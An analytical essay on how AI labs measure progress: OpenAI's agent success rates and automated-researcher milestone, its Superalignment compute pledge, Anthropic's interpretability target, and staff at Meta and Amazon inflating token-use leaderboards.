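In November, OpenAI released an update on how much human help agents needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was rapid, but a month after OpenAI declared the milestone met, agents still needed help with, or failed at, about two thirds of the longer tasks. None of these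 percentages covers tasks of several days, which the definition explicitly includes.

Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the software that runs finished models for users. Researchers could therefore raise the average success rate by delegating more monitoring, even if the agents didn't improve. An even mix of these two kinds of job gives a success rate of 52%, while a mix with 80% monitoring gives 68%. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. The average could also understate improvement, since researchers who come to trust agents give them harder work.

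A system that finishes only 35% of its tasks alone can still save researchers time, depending on how long it takes to explain each task and check the result. Suppose each success saves a researcher six hours, and each attempt takes half an hour to explain and check. The average saving is 0.35 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.6 hours per task. If explaining and checking take two and a half hours instead, the researcher loses an average of 0.4 hours per task, even though the success rate is the same.

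Real tasks are a much harder test than competitions and benchmarks. When announcing the goal in 2025, Pachocki said that OpenAI's models could already handle problems that take people about five hours, citing the models' results in a programming olympiad. Five months later, agents finished only 13% of researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's November data with forecasters' estimates of task length, which are based on benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task length was 33 times that of the tasks agents managed inside OpenAI. To its credit, OpenAI published the less flattering data when it could have announced its milestone with a benchmark score alone.

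OpenAI's September caveats cover most of these problems. It called its measurements preliminary and said it was uncertain how the amount of code its teams produce relates to research progress. It expected overall progress to be slower than the individual figures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. But the November update lists lines of code and experiments under the heading "Outputs", which invites readers to treat them as measures of research progress despite those caveats.

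OpenAI probably reached the goal under its own definition, which sets no success rate. There is weaker support for Pachocki's original claim that the system would meaningfully accelerate researchers. OpenAI described that as an impression that many of its staff share and that is consistent with the measurements.

The goal also led OpenAI to deliberately put less effort into other work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the company could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but has given this lower priority because automated research, including research on alignment, is more urgent.

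### Targets for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people within four years. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

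The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of computing power had never come close to 20%.

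There was no agreed way to calculate how much computing power OpenAI had pledged. If OpenAI had 100 units a year in July 2023 and 400 two years later, a promise of 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total to 5%. If the 20 units had to last four years, the team would get 5 a year, or 1.25% of the later total. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never told the team which reading was right. Managers could therefore refuse a request and still believe they were keeping the promise, and nobody outside could prove they weren't.

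OpenAI can reserve computing power for a chosen purpose. Pachocki said on the April podcast that the company explicitly sets aside a large part of its computing for the methods it considers most scalable, even when this is not the most efficient use at the time. The pledge to the Superalignment team was meant to provide similar protection for safety research, which competes for the same chips and rarely produces anything a company can sell.

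The four-year deadline runs until July 2027, but in September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The plan for an automated alignment researcher continues as part of OpenAI's larger goal of an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes to use for alignment work, so its safety research now depends partly on reaching a capability milestone first.

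Anthropic's best-known safety research target concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". The goal has a deadline, but "reliably" and "most" would need numbers before anyone could tell whether Anthropic had met it. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems, so it is hard to tell what share a method detects.

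On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team would put less effort into a complete account of how models work and more into safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into readable text were improving. Anthropic already uses such methods in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

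The timing is consistent with a deadline pushing researchers from deep questions to quick results, but also with other explanations. The team says it changed course because of what it learned about which methods work, which would be a good reason. Anthropic had also announced three days earlier that it was delaying its next model, partly to improve alignment, so the whole company had reason to want usable safety tools soon. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, after the target year has ended, which counts slightly against the idea that the team was rushing to meet the target.

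The change may even make the 2027 goal more reachable, because detecting a problem does not require a full explanation of the model. The downside, if there is one, will be missing discoveries that slower work would have made. The experiments on learning goals support exploring when a task is unfamiliar, but they can't show whether this team has stopped exploring too soon.

### Claudeonomics

A company could quickly raise its figures for AI use by ranking employees on them. OpenAI has such a leaderboard, according to Munis, and its heaviest user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026. The leaderboard makes the usage figures weaker evidence of faster research, since some researchers may have been competing for rank. No report appears to accuse OpenAI's staff of inflating their counts, but some reports do accuse staff at Meta and Amazon.

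A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and displayed the top 250. In one 30-day period, all the tracked employees together used over 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for one of Anthropic's models, this would have cost $1.4 million, though Meta may have paid less.

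Some employees left AI agents working for hours to raise their totals. Every token counted was really used, just as the rat tails in Hanoi were real. Munis does not say how many employees did this or how much of the 60 trillion tokens came from it.

The count can also reward bad habits in people who aren't trying to game it. An agent typically rereads the whole session so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the next and 100,000 at the hundredth, for a total of about 5 million. Someone with the tidier habit of splitting the same hundred steps into two sessions of 50 uses about 2.6 million and so ranks lower.

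Claudeonomics went offline in April 2026, two days after The Information reported on it. According to a notice on the site, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked, so the removal is not evidence that Meta considered the count harmful. The company kept a separate official dashboard of token use, mainly for software engineers.

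In January, Meta overhauled its performance reviews to offer its best performers bonuses of 200% or more. There is no public evidence that token counts influenced these bonuses, but Chao and Larkin's experiments on cheating suggest that rank alone can motivate people.

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon employees were giving the company's internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. According to Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, one of them described "so much pressure" to use such tools. Amazon did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s questions. It had given an assurance that token counts would not affect reviews. That assurance and the employees' anxiety could both be sincere, because a manager who can see a ranking may form an opinion from it without mentioning it in a review.

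Both accounts are testimony that these articles took from other news organisations, and neither includes a measurement of wasted use. But they describe the same behaviour, and the people involved had little to gain by inventing it.

### The case for counting

Companies have a legitimate reason to reward AI use. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive. He also thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy, because people who expect to succeed by using more of a resource will use more of it. The same incentive can lead a reluctant engineer to try an agent and an enthusiast to leave one running all night.

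Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a full salary on tokens and had become 5 to 10 times more productive. If so, the engineer costs twice as much and produces at least five times as much, which cuts the cost of each unit of work by at least 60%. The spending would pay for itself if output more than doubled. But this is a manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer, and it doesn't show how much the same budget would help an average one.

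Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and proposed a minimum, saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. He did not explain why half of salary was the right level. Nvidia profits when anyone uses more AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have a similar interest because they have invested heavily in the technology they want their staff to use.

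The better evidence on how AI use affects output is mixed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers misjudged how much AI tools helped them, which is a good reason to distrust estimates like Bosworth's, though those tools are now well out of date. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that heavy use can speed up research. But neither study tested whether ranking people by token use makes them more productive, and no company appears to have published a comparison of teams with and without a leaderboard.

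The benefit Luria describes comes mainly from getting people to start. A company could count how many employees have used an agent for a real piece of work. That count can't exceed the size of its staff, and it gives nobody a reason to leave agents running. To find out whether heavier use is worth the money, the company would have to look at the work itself, for example, how often colleagues later had to repair code that agents wrote.
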